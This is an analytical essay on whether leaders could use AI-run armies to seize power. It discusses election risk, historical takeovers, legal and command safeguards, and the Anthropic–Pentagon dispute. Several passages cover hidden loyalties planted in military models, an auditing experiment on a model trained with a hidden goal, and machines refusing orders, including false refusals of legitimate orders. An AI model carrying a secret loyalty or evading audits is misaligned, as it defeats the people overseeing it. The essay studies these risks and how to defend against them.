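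The participant offered no evidence for the 5% figure, except to say that countries have elected foolish and dangerous people before. As a rough comparison, suppose that thirty wealthy democracies each held an election every four years for fifty years. If one election in twenty produced a leader who dismantled democracy, there would have been about 19 such leaders. In a 1997 article, the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975 had ever collapsed. Scholars often cite Hungary and Turkey as later exceptions, but even a generous count of such cases would fall well short of 19.

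The participant had anticipated this objection, and argued that American presidents have seldom become tyrants because checks and balances kept them from having enough power. The historical record shows only how many leaders both wanted to dismantle democracy and could. The 5% figure is meant to also include those who would do it if they had the machines, and nobody has data on how many would.

Elections are also not independent, because the same person can win more than once. The thirteen American presidential elections from 1976 to 2024 produced only eight different winners, and if each new person carries a 5% risk, the chance of at least one dangerous president among eight is 34%. Parties and voters also change slowly, so a country that elects one dangerous leader may be likely to elect another. If half of all possible futures have a healthy political culture with no risk, and the other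 half have a 10% risk at each election, the average risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one dangerous leader in thirteen elections falls to 37%, because the bad elections cluster in the same futures.

The wrong person would not automatically have "total control", contrary to the participant's assumption. A leader too foolish to understand the danger may also be too foolish to organise a takeover, and a competent one would still need some crews to cooperate. If only one dangerous leader in five could seize power, the risk per election would be 1%.

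| Assumption | Chance over fifty years |
|---|---|
| 5% at each election, added | 62.5% |
| 5% at each election, compounded | 47% |
| 10% at each election in half of possible futures, none in the rest | 37% |
| 5% for each of eight different presidents | 34% |
| 5% at each election, but only one dangerous leader in five can seize power | 12% |

None of these numbers is a forecast. But even a 12% chance of permanent dictatorship would be a very high risk to accept, so correcting the participant's arithmetic does not refute the argument.

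### Whether voters reject undemocratic candidates

If voters reliably rejected candidates who threatened democracy, the risk per election might be far below 5%. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether voters do this. They asked about 1,700 Americans to choose between imaginary candidates for a state legislature in more than a dozen pairs. The candidates' party, policies, age, sex, race and career varied at random. Some candidates were also randomly assigned an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, prosecuting critical journalists, or having the governor ignore court rulings by judges from the other party. Random assignment let the researchers separate the effect of the undemocratic position from everything else about a candidate.

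Candidates lost about 11.7% of the vote on average when they took an undemocratic position. When Graham and Svolik looked only at pairs of candidates that resembled real elections, with a Democrat and a Republican who held their parties' usual policies, the loss fell to 3.5%, so a candidate who would otherwise have won by more than about seven points would still have won. Most people disapproved of the undemocratic positions, but they disliked the other party more. Only about 13% of voters would abandon their own party's candidate over such a position when the alternative was from the other party.

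Choosing between imaginary candidates has no real consequences, so Graham and Svolik also examined a real election. On the evening before Montana's 2017 special election for Congress, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, attacked a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so they could compare votes cast before and after the attack. Gianforte won, but he seems to have lost some support in politically mixed precincts and very little where most voters were firm partisans.

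Later evidence mostly supports the finding that the penalty is small. Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall studied the 2022 American elections, in which many Republican candidates claimed that Joe Biden had not won in 2020. In statewide races these candidates did about two or three percentage points worse than other Republicans. This is close to the 3.5% in the experiment and was enough to decide several close contests. A small penalty can therefore protect democracy in an evenly divided country, but it does almost nothing in a safe seat.

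Suthan Krishnarajan questioned the assumption that voters knowingly trade democracy for policies they want. In surveys from the United States and more than twenty other democracies, he found that people tend to see a politician's behaviour as democratic when they like the politician's policies. Such voters already value democracy and would not think they were giving it up, so teaching them to value it more would not help much.

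Alia Braley, Gabriel Lenz and colleagues reported in 2023 that Americans greatly overestimate how willing their political opponents are to break democratic rules. People who were told the true figures became less willing to support breaking the rules themselves. A robot army could make this suspicion much worse. If each party feared that the other would use the machines to stay in power, its supporters might accept using them first as self-defence.

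Graham and Svolik's participants also had an easier task than real voters, because they could read each candidate's undemocratic position stated plainly on the screen. A real candidate who plans to misuse an army can keep quiet about it, and another may decide to misuse it only after taking office.

### Elected leaders who dismantled democracy

By Svolik's count, executive takeovers made up about four in five democratic breakdowns since 2000, far more than military coups. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden asks several thousand experts to rate political institutions around the world. In March 2025 it reported that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic. Twenty-seven of these had been democracies when the decline began, and only nine of the 27 remained so.

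Nayib Bukele's career in El Salvador shows that voters can watch a leader use soldiers against a legislature and still give him more power. He won the presidency in 2019 with 53% of the vote. In February 2020 he brought armed soldiers into the legislature to press its members to approve a loan for the security forces. A year later, voters gave his party a two-thirds majority, and the new legislature dismissed the judges of the constitutional court on its first day. Their replacements let him run again although the constitution forbade immediate re-election. He won about 85% of the vote in 2024, largely because his mass arrests had broken the gangs that terrorised the country. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

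V-Dem's figures may exaggerate how often such declines are fatal, because a country that has recovered drops off the list of those in decline. Marina Nord and colleagues, also at V-Dem, found that 52% of all episodes since 1900 eventually reversed, as did 73% of those in the past thirty years. In Poland, a government that had spent eight years bringing courts and public television under its control lost its majority in 2023 and left office. Andrew Little and Anne Meng have questioned whether democracy is declining worldwide. They found little change in measures that do not depend on expert judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic.

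These recoveries happened where a government still needed people who could desert it, so they are poor evidence of what would happen in a country whose leader did not need such people.

### Germany, 1932 to 1934

The participant with the 5% estimate named Adolf Hitler as a dangerous leader whom desperate people had empowered. Hitler came to power with millions of votes but never won a majority in a free election. In the presidential run-off of April 1932, he lost to the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, by 36.8% to 53%. The results of the next three parliamentary elections were as follows.

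| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 of 608 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 of 584 |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 288 of 647 |

The Nazi Party was losing support when President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, nine months after voters had rejected Hitler for the presidency. No party had a majority, and chancellors who relied on the president's emergency powers had governed Germany for almost three years. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, persuaded Hindenburg that conservatives could control Hitler, and the first cabinet contained only two other Nazis. A model that treats each election as a single random draw leaves out this route to power.

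On 27 February a fire destroyed the parliament building, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly. Police arrested thousands of Communists. Storm troopers beat up opponents during the campaign for the March election, but the Nazis still needed their nationalist allies for a majority.

Hitler then asked parliament for an Enabling Act, which would let his cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority. On 23 March the deputies met in an opera house with storm troopers inside and around it. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend, because they were in prison or in hiding. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, and only the Social Democrats opposed it. If every elected deputy had been free to vote, the Communists, the Social Democrats and the 73 members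 of the Catholic Centre Party could have blocked it together. But the Centre's leaders accepted Hitler's promises about the rights of the Church and voted in favour. By July the Nazis were the only legal party.

Hitler still did not fully control the army. Its officers distrusted the storm troopers, who far outnumbered them and whose leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted to absorb the army into his organisation. At the end of June 1934 Hitler had Röhm and at least 80 other people killed. The army supplied weapons and transport for the operation, and its leaders accepted the murder of two generals. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over his powers, and soldiers throughout Germany swore unconditional obedience to Hitler by name that same day. Under the republic they had sworn loyalty to the constitution. Most historians think that the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, and another general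 proposed the new oath themselves, hoping to bind Hitler more closely to the army.

The process took eighteen months, less than half an American presidential term, and throughout it Hitler had to bargain with people who could have stopped him. To win the army's support, he gave it what it wanted and destroyed much of his own party's armed wing. He would have had much less reason to make that deal if he had had machines that obeyed the chancellor. The oath was also a weaker bond than a machine's programming. Many officers later cited the oath as their reason for not resisting, but those who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 had sworn it too.

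### Whether power would corrupt most leaders

The participant thought 5% was too low because the power of a robot army would corrupt most presidents. Lord Acton, a Victorian historian, wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. If this is true, careful voting would help little, because a good candidate would become a bad president.

Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea that power corrupts. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues had student leaders divide money between themselves and a group of followers. Leaders who had more followers and more ways of dividing the money were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Leaders who had scored well on an honesty test behaved better at first, but the difference faded over time. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues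 had found in 2012 that power made people less selfish if being moral was an important part of how they saw themselves, and more selfish if it was not. The leaders in the 2015 study were also taking only a few francs from fellow students, which is very different from overthrowing a constitution.

Mila Versteeg and colleagues studied presidents around the world who reached their term limits after 2000 and found that at least a third tried to stay longer. Of those, none simply ignored the constitution. Most tried to amend it, and others asked a friendly court to reinterpret it or put a loyal successor in their place. Most presidents left on time, including many in countries with weak institutions. But they faced courts, rivals and armies that might have resisted, so we can't tell how many left because they wanted to.

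The Roman Republic gave some men something closer to absolute power. In an emergency, a consul could name a dictator, whose orders overrode those of other officials for up to six months. Romans appointed several dozen dictators between about 500 and 202 BC, and nearly all resigned when the job was done, often within weeks. Temporary power did not corrupt most of them, but their soldiers were citizens who expected to go home, and their fellow aristocrats could prosecute them afterwards. Once generals had professional armies that depended on them for land and pay, Sulla and then Julius Caesar took the dictatorship without a time limit.

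These cases suggest that opportunity matters at least as much as character. Forethought similarly argues that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear chance to do so. If so, a robot army would not only give existing tyrants a better weapon but also tempt some leaders who would otherwise have served their terms and retired. Suppose that one leader in three would misuse such an army, the same share that tried to outstay their terms. There would then be a 56% chance that at least one of the first two leaders to inherit it would misuse it. The participant's guess of 5% would be far too low, although "most" leaders would still be an exaggeration.

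### Before and after the army is complete

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political theorists had spent too long asking who should rule, when the more important question was how people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. On this view, elections do not have to select good leaders every time, as long as voters can correct their mistakes. The evidence supports Popper's modest expectations, since voters are poor at spotting dangerous candidates but have often removed bad governments.

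Voters can still correct mistakes while the army is being built. If construction takes eight years, an American president faces at least one election before it is finished, and voters also choose a new House of Representatives every two years. They can replace the president or elect a Congress that refuses to pay for more machines. But they are least likely to do so in the participant's scenario, because the president who builds the army is popular and trustworthy. Voters would have to object to a weapon because of what some unknown person might do with it ten years later, and the companies and towns that make the machines would have good reason to oppose voters who did.

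After the army is complete, voters can still choose a new leader, but the old one has to agree to leave. Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022 and remained in office until the end of the year. In those two months he discussed with the heads of the armed forces ways of overturning the result. The commanders of the army and the air force later testified that they had refused to take part. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

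In Venezuela the soldiers made the opposite choice. After the presidential election of July 2024, the opposition published tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines, which showed its candidate with about twice as many votes as Nicolás Maduro. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The generals supported him, the police arrested about two thousand people, and he stayed in office until American forces seized him in January 2026.

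A defeated American president commands the armed forces for about eleven weeks after the election. Trying to stay in office with the help of human soldiers is risky during those weeks, because every officer knows who the next commander-in-chief will be and may have to answer to that person. A machine would follow the defeated president's orders until noon on 20 January, and would continue to do so after that only if nobody had changed the list of people who can command it.

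## Checks and balances on command of the machines

Somebody has to keep the list of people who can command an automated force. In the United States, the Defense Department would do this, and the president can dismiss its secretary. The list would therefore restrain officers and technicians much better than it would restrain the president, unless another institution shared control of it.

### American law today

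Five existing safeguards would apply to a president who tried to turn armed machines on the country's own institutions.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Who enforces it | How a president could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of funds | Building and maintaining the force | Congress and the officials who make payments | Veto restrictions, declare an emergency, use money from other budgets |
| Court rulings | Illegal orders that somebody challenges in time | Judges and the officials who carry out their rulings | Ignore the ruling or appoint friendly judges |
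| Limits on using troops at home | Soldiers doing police work | Federal prosecutors and judges | Invoke the Insurrection Act or use a civilian agency |
| Duty to refuse unlawful orders | Plainly criminal orders | Soldiers, and courts-martial afterwards | Replace those who refuse, pardon those who obey |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Weapons that are untested or leave too little to human judgement | Senior Pentagon officials | Rewrite or waive the directive |

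Congress's control of money works best as a check while factories are still building the force. The Constitution lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time, so a president has to keep returning for approval. But a president can also divert money that was budgeted for other purposes. In 2019 Congress gave President Trump much less than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. He declared an emergency, moved several billion dollars from military budgets to the wall, and vetoed two resolutions that would have ended the emergency. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president can block an override with the support of just over a third of one house.

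Withholding money would do less to stop a robot force once it has been built. Soldiers expect regular pay, and when a budget dispute threatened it in October 2025, the US administration had to use about $8 billion in research funds to cover their salaries. A force of stored drones would need salaries only for its crews.

Courts usually control a president through the president's subordinates. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the country's steel mills and prevent a strike. The companies sued Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and Truman gave the mills back. A judge can fine or jail an official who defies a ruling. If a president could send orders straight to machines, there might be no such official to threaten. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which also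 answers to the president.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home without authority from the Constitution or Congress. It would presumably cover an officer who sent army drones to patrol a city. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, prosecutors have hardly ever used the act, and a president can pardon offenders. The Insurrection Act also creates a large exception, letting a president send troops into a state without its consent if the president considers it necessary to suppress a rebellion or enforce federal law. Abolishing the exception would be risky too, because Dwight Eisenhower used it in 1957 to protect nine Black students whom the governor of Arkansas had kept out of a school in Little Rock.

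In June 2025 Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard members and 700 marines to Los Angeles under a different law, against the governor's wishes. A federal judge ruled in September that the deployment had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, but by then most of the troops had left. In December the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the Guard in Chicago while a lawsuit continued, and he withdrew Guard troops from several cities. The courts were slow to restrain him, and could do so only because he and the troops complied.

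The act does not cover civilian agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the border and immigration police. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department has revised its AI policy so that its chief AI officer can waive any of the policy's requirements, including bans on particular uses. The officer must document the reasons and still obey the law and government-wide policy, but the limits the department set for itself now depend on one of its own officials.

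American soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and villagers they were about to kill, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. A court-martial later convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 civilians and rejected his defence that he had followed orders. The threat of a court-martial cannot influence a machine, only its operator, and an operator who supervises a hundred machines may not see what each is doing.

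A president can weaken this duty without changing the law. Commanders rely on military lawyers to tell them whether an order is legal. In February 2025 Hegseth announced he was replacing the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, and said he did not want lawyers who were roadblocks to a president's orders.

Only the Pentagon's directive deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a commander can exercise the required judgement by deciding how, when and where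 to use the weapon, so nobody has to approve each shot. The directive is mainly meant to prevent accidents, so a weapon that reliably attacked whomever the president chose might do well in its tests.

The directive is internal policy, which makes it easy to change. The presidential memorandum that ordered the current update, signed on 5 June 2026, also requires yearly reviews afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) worried that a faster process would cut testing and leave commanders less room for judgement. The 90-day deadline for the update passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's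 *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders would have trouble measuring the effect of any change. Coons and Reed's proposed *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would write review requirements into statute. A president could not repeal a statute alone, but could still appoint the officials who carry out the reviews.

The directive and Congress's control of money can stop a machine before anyone uses it. Court rulings, the limits on domestic troops and the duty to refuse unlawful orders mostly depend on someone declining to carry out an order. Automation would leave these three in force but remove many of the people who could refuse.

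### The comparison with nuclear weapons

One sceptic in the 2013 thread took comfort from the fact that no unauthorised person has ever detonated an American nuclear bomb. Many of the weapons have locks that prevent a crew from arming them without a code from higher command, and two people must act together to launch a missile. These rules guard against a rogue officer, a thief or a technician who loses his mind. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the air force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The air force has denied this.

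None of these rules restrains the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. An officer with a briefcase stays close by. To order a launch, the president reads out a code to prove his identity, and the order goes to the crews. The defense secretary has no veto. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and discharged him. The following year, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House, though he had no legal power to do so. The nuclear system relies on crews to obey quickly, so it already resembles the obedient force a tyrant would want.

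Fourteen American presidents have held the authority to order a nuclear strike without using it against their own country, but none had anything to gain by doing so. The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how little nuclear weapons help someone who wants to take over a government. The plotters detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and controlled the briefcases needed to authorise a nuclear launch. Their coup still collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament through a crowd of civilians, and nuclear weapons could not do that job for them.

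Nuclear weapons spend nearly all their time in storage or on alert, and any launch is an extraordinary event. A robot army, by contrast, might patrol streets every day, so its commanders would give thousands of routine orders and would not tolerate a lock that needed two codes for each one.

A version of the two-person rule might work for armed machines at home, and might be easier to apply to the president there than with nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to stop a president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war, but none has passed. The usual reason for leaving the nuclear decision to one person is that an enemy missile can arrive within half an hour. A decision to send armed machines into an American city can almost always wait long enough for a second person to consider it. Congress could require a second code from somebody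 the president cannot dismiss, such as a judge. This would work only if the machines rejected orders without that code and the president could not replace the software that checks it.

### Dividing command and checking the software

Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or require approval from several senior officials, and judges could also have a veto. These checks would block a coup by a single commander and, if well designed, one by the president.

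The limit on machines per commander would have to be low. If 2,000 machines are enough to seize a few buildings, a force of 1.6 million would need at least 800 separate commanders. A number like that is normal in a human army, which at the same size would have well over a thousand battalion commanders. But a human army needs those officers to pass on the president's orders. An automated force would not, so a president could present removing them as an efficiency measure. Dividing command would also prevent a coup only if the other commanders actively opposed it. If they merely kept their own machines out of it, a tenth of the force could be enough to seize power.

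Joint approval can be a very strong safeguard or a nearly worthless one, depending on who chooses the officials. Suppose each official has an 80% chance of refusing to approve a coup, independently of the others. If the president can try three officials and needs only one to agree, the chance of getting approval is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If all three have to agree, it is 0.2³, or less than 1%. But if the president can replace anyone who refuses, he or she would need to try only five candidates per post on average, or fifteen in total, to fill all three posts with willing officials.

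In October 1973, Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused and lost his job, and the third-ranking official in the Justice Department carried out the order that evening. The refusals barely delayed the dismissal, but the resignations made it a scandal, and Nixon was out of office within ten months. A president who already controlled armed machines might not have to worry about a scandal.

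Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would build and provide autonomous systems for the whole American military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. If regional commanders controlled the machines after delivery, command would still be divided. But a headquarters that also sent out the machines' software updates could have some control over them outside the formal chain of command.

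Forethought proposes buying from several companies to protect against hidden loyalties, because one dishonest executive could then compromise only part of the force. Procurement officials would enforce this by spreading their contracts, and a leader could undo it by favouring one supplier or letting the companies merge. But buying from several companies also makes it harder for any of them to restrain the state, because the government can replace a company that refuses to take part, as the Pentagon replaced Google on Project Maven.

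Forethought also proposes that developers train military systems to obey the law and that independent testers try to make them break it. This would stop crude orders, such as one to arrest a legislature, but many leaders have changed the law before abusing it. Hitler had the Enabling Act, and Nayib Bukele's party replaced El Salvador's constitutional judges. A law-abiding machine would have obeyed both men after those changes. Forethought admits it is unclear how a system should interpret ambiguous law when the parties to a dispute contradict each other. It adds that some preparations for a coup, such as putting a secret loyalty into a model, may be legal, so developers would have to prohibit them separately.

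Audits are meant to find such loyalties. Forethought wants outside experts to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested the idea in 2025 by training a language model to pursue a hidden goal and giving four teams a few days to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only question the model and could not see its training data or internal workings. The teams knew they were taking part in a test, and the people who planted the goal did not use the resources of a leading AI company to thwart them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that auditors need the full access Forethought demands than that audits work in general. An executive could refuse that access, and a government could block it by classifying the model.

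A cheaper measure would help detect changes made after delivery. Forethought suggests calculating a digital fingerprint of each model when training ends and storing copies in several safe places. Inspectors could later recalculate it to check whether anyone had altered the model. But a fingerprint cannot show whether the original model was trustworthy, and every update changes it, so someone has to decide which updates are legitimate.

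Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It argues that removing them is harder and more conspicuous when they are well established and cause little inconvenience. It also thinks leaders have a reason to accept them now, because nobody yet knows whose machines will be the most powerful.

### Machines that judge their orders

The AI company Anthropic has tried to build the soldier's refusal into its general-purpose model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants its training to produce. It asks the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even if the request comes from Anthropic, as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article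 in the *California Law Review*, points out. The constitution gives much the same reason as La Boétie, that seizures of power have historically needed many helpers.

An absolute rule covers the worst cases. It bans helping anyone seize "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control", as quoted in a commentary by the University of Oxford (2026). In less extreme cases, the model has to weigh whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, voters and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Yoon's attempt to stop a vote in South Korea would have been easy enough to identify by these criteria, but Bukele's rise would have been much harder to judge because he acted openly and used a majority that voters had given him.

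The safeguard also depends on who owns the model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* page states that the document covers general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Nobody can sue the company for breaking the document, which Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes as a training tool rather than a source of legal liability. The blogger Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, accepts that Anthropic has to be able to revise such an early draft, but objects that it leaves open who controls the revisions. An essay in Lawfare adds that a real constitution protects the ruled by limiting their ruler's power, which this one does not set out to do. A government that obtained the model could also retrain it without the clause.

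Even if it works, the refusal is limited. Askell and colleagues want Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other values for now, because training is imperfect and a model may have bad values without anyone realising. Claude may decline to help, but it should not resist correction or shutdown by people with the proper authority. A robot army built on the same principle would stop in the middle of a coup, but somebody else would have to arrest the plotters.

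Critics of such refusals worry that machines would also refuse legitimate orders. Suppose a force receives a million orders a year and ten of them are part of a plot. If the machines recognise 99% of the bad orders and refuse 0.1% of the good ones, they will refuse about ten bad orders and a thousand good ones, so only about one refusal in a hundred would be justified. Officers would soon demand a way to override the refusals, and a plotter could then use it too.

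Soldiers also misjudge orders, but they don't all do so at once. If the machines share software, one error could make the whole force refuse a legitimate order, and an enemy who knew this could fake evidence of a coup during an invasion. Plotters could also trick the machines into helping a coup, as German officers tricked the Berlin guard battalion in 1944. Even without faked evidence, it can be hard to tell which orders are legitimate. At Little Rock in 1957, the governor and the president both claimed to be keeping order, and both had soldiers. A simple rule against using troops on local officials would have favoured the governor.

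Designers could reduce these errors by giving machines less to judge. A machine could require a second authorisation for any order to use force inside its own country, whether or not the order was part of a coup. Abroad, it would need only the usual authorisation. This rule would leave the difficult judgement to a person, but it would not protect foreigners, and it would work only if nobody could deceive the machine about its location.

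### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over whether a company may limit how the military uses its AI. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to give up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

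On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the evening of 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise the Pentagon would end the contract, worth up to $200 million. It also threatened to label the company a risk to the military supply chain, or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Amodei refused. He said the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

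On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The government had previously reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The designation required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with the company. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

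Amodei had argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to run weapons without people, and that AI could combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of any American's life. On this view, a promise to stay within the law protects too little, because the law was written before anyone could do such things. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. His position also rests on a company's ordinary freedom to decide what it sells.

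The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But it argued that a private vendor should not set the limits, and that the military must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose. This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can replace a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon, but neither chose Anthropic's chief executive. A company that can block a use it considers unsafe could also block an operation that Congress had approved, perhaps while soldiers depended on it. The argument is weaker where the president can have the rules changed without asking Congress, as with the directive on autonomous weapons.

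In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled largely in Anthropic's favour and called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. According to Mondaq, she relied partly on an internal Pentagon memo that gave Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. Lin also found that the company had been given no chance to respond and that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works.

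The appeals court in Washington, hearing the case under the other statute, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, because the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who did not think the statute covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

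The majority's worry resembles Forethought's about hidden loyalties. A company that can build a refusal into a model can also build in other behaviour, and a military cannot safely rely on a weapon that obeys its manufacturer. The important difference, which Henderson's dissent points to, is that Anthropic announced its restrictions and negotiated over them, so the Pentagon knew what it was getting and could buy something else. A rule that treats open restrictions as harshly as secret ones gives companies less reason to disclose them.

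The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in department work, but the appeals ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the administration asked the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s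 Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided by then.

Forethought considers contracts between AI companies and governments a particularly promising way to divide power, and this dispute was the first major test of one. The contract limits did not hold. Anthropic kept its rules but lost the customer to its competitors. It did win a ruling that the government may not punish it for speaking publicly, and the public learned from the dispute what the Pentagon had asked for.

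### A treaty ban

Daniel Suarez proposed an international ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, and most governments now want binding rules. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on these weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained, according to Fakti's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”*.

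The vote could not start negotiations, because that decision belonged to the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decide by consensus and met in Geneva in November. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but had not decided whether the rules should be binding. Supporters wanted to negotiate a treaty in 2027. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

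The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, attributes their failure to Russian objections. The parties agreed to two more years of work on an instrument that may have no legal force. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

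The supporters could write a treaty without the objectors, as governments did with landmines in 1997. The United States never joined that treaty, but it gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU. But governments can leave such a treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would withdraw from the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia.

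A ban would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat secretly developed biological weapons for years in violation of a treaty, even though the work required laboratories and production plants.

The scope of a ban matters as much as its enforcement in stopping a domestic tyrant. The convention covers armed conflict, so a new protocol under it might not apply when police use machines against unarmed protesters. The chemical weapons treaty has a similar gap, because it forbids tear gas in war but allows it for riot control. A ban would also restrict only machines that kill without human approval, so a tyrant could comply by having a few thousand closely watched operators approve each attack, much as the reader of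 Roff's post imagined.

### Armed citizens

If no institution can be trusted with the machines, citizens might hold comparable weapons. In *Federalist* No. 46 (1788), James Madison calculated that the United States could support a standing army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, who would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens. His argument depended on armies being small compared with the population, but automation could let a few people command a large force. If one person could operate a hundred machines, 5,000 operators could send out about as many machines as Madison counted militiamen.

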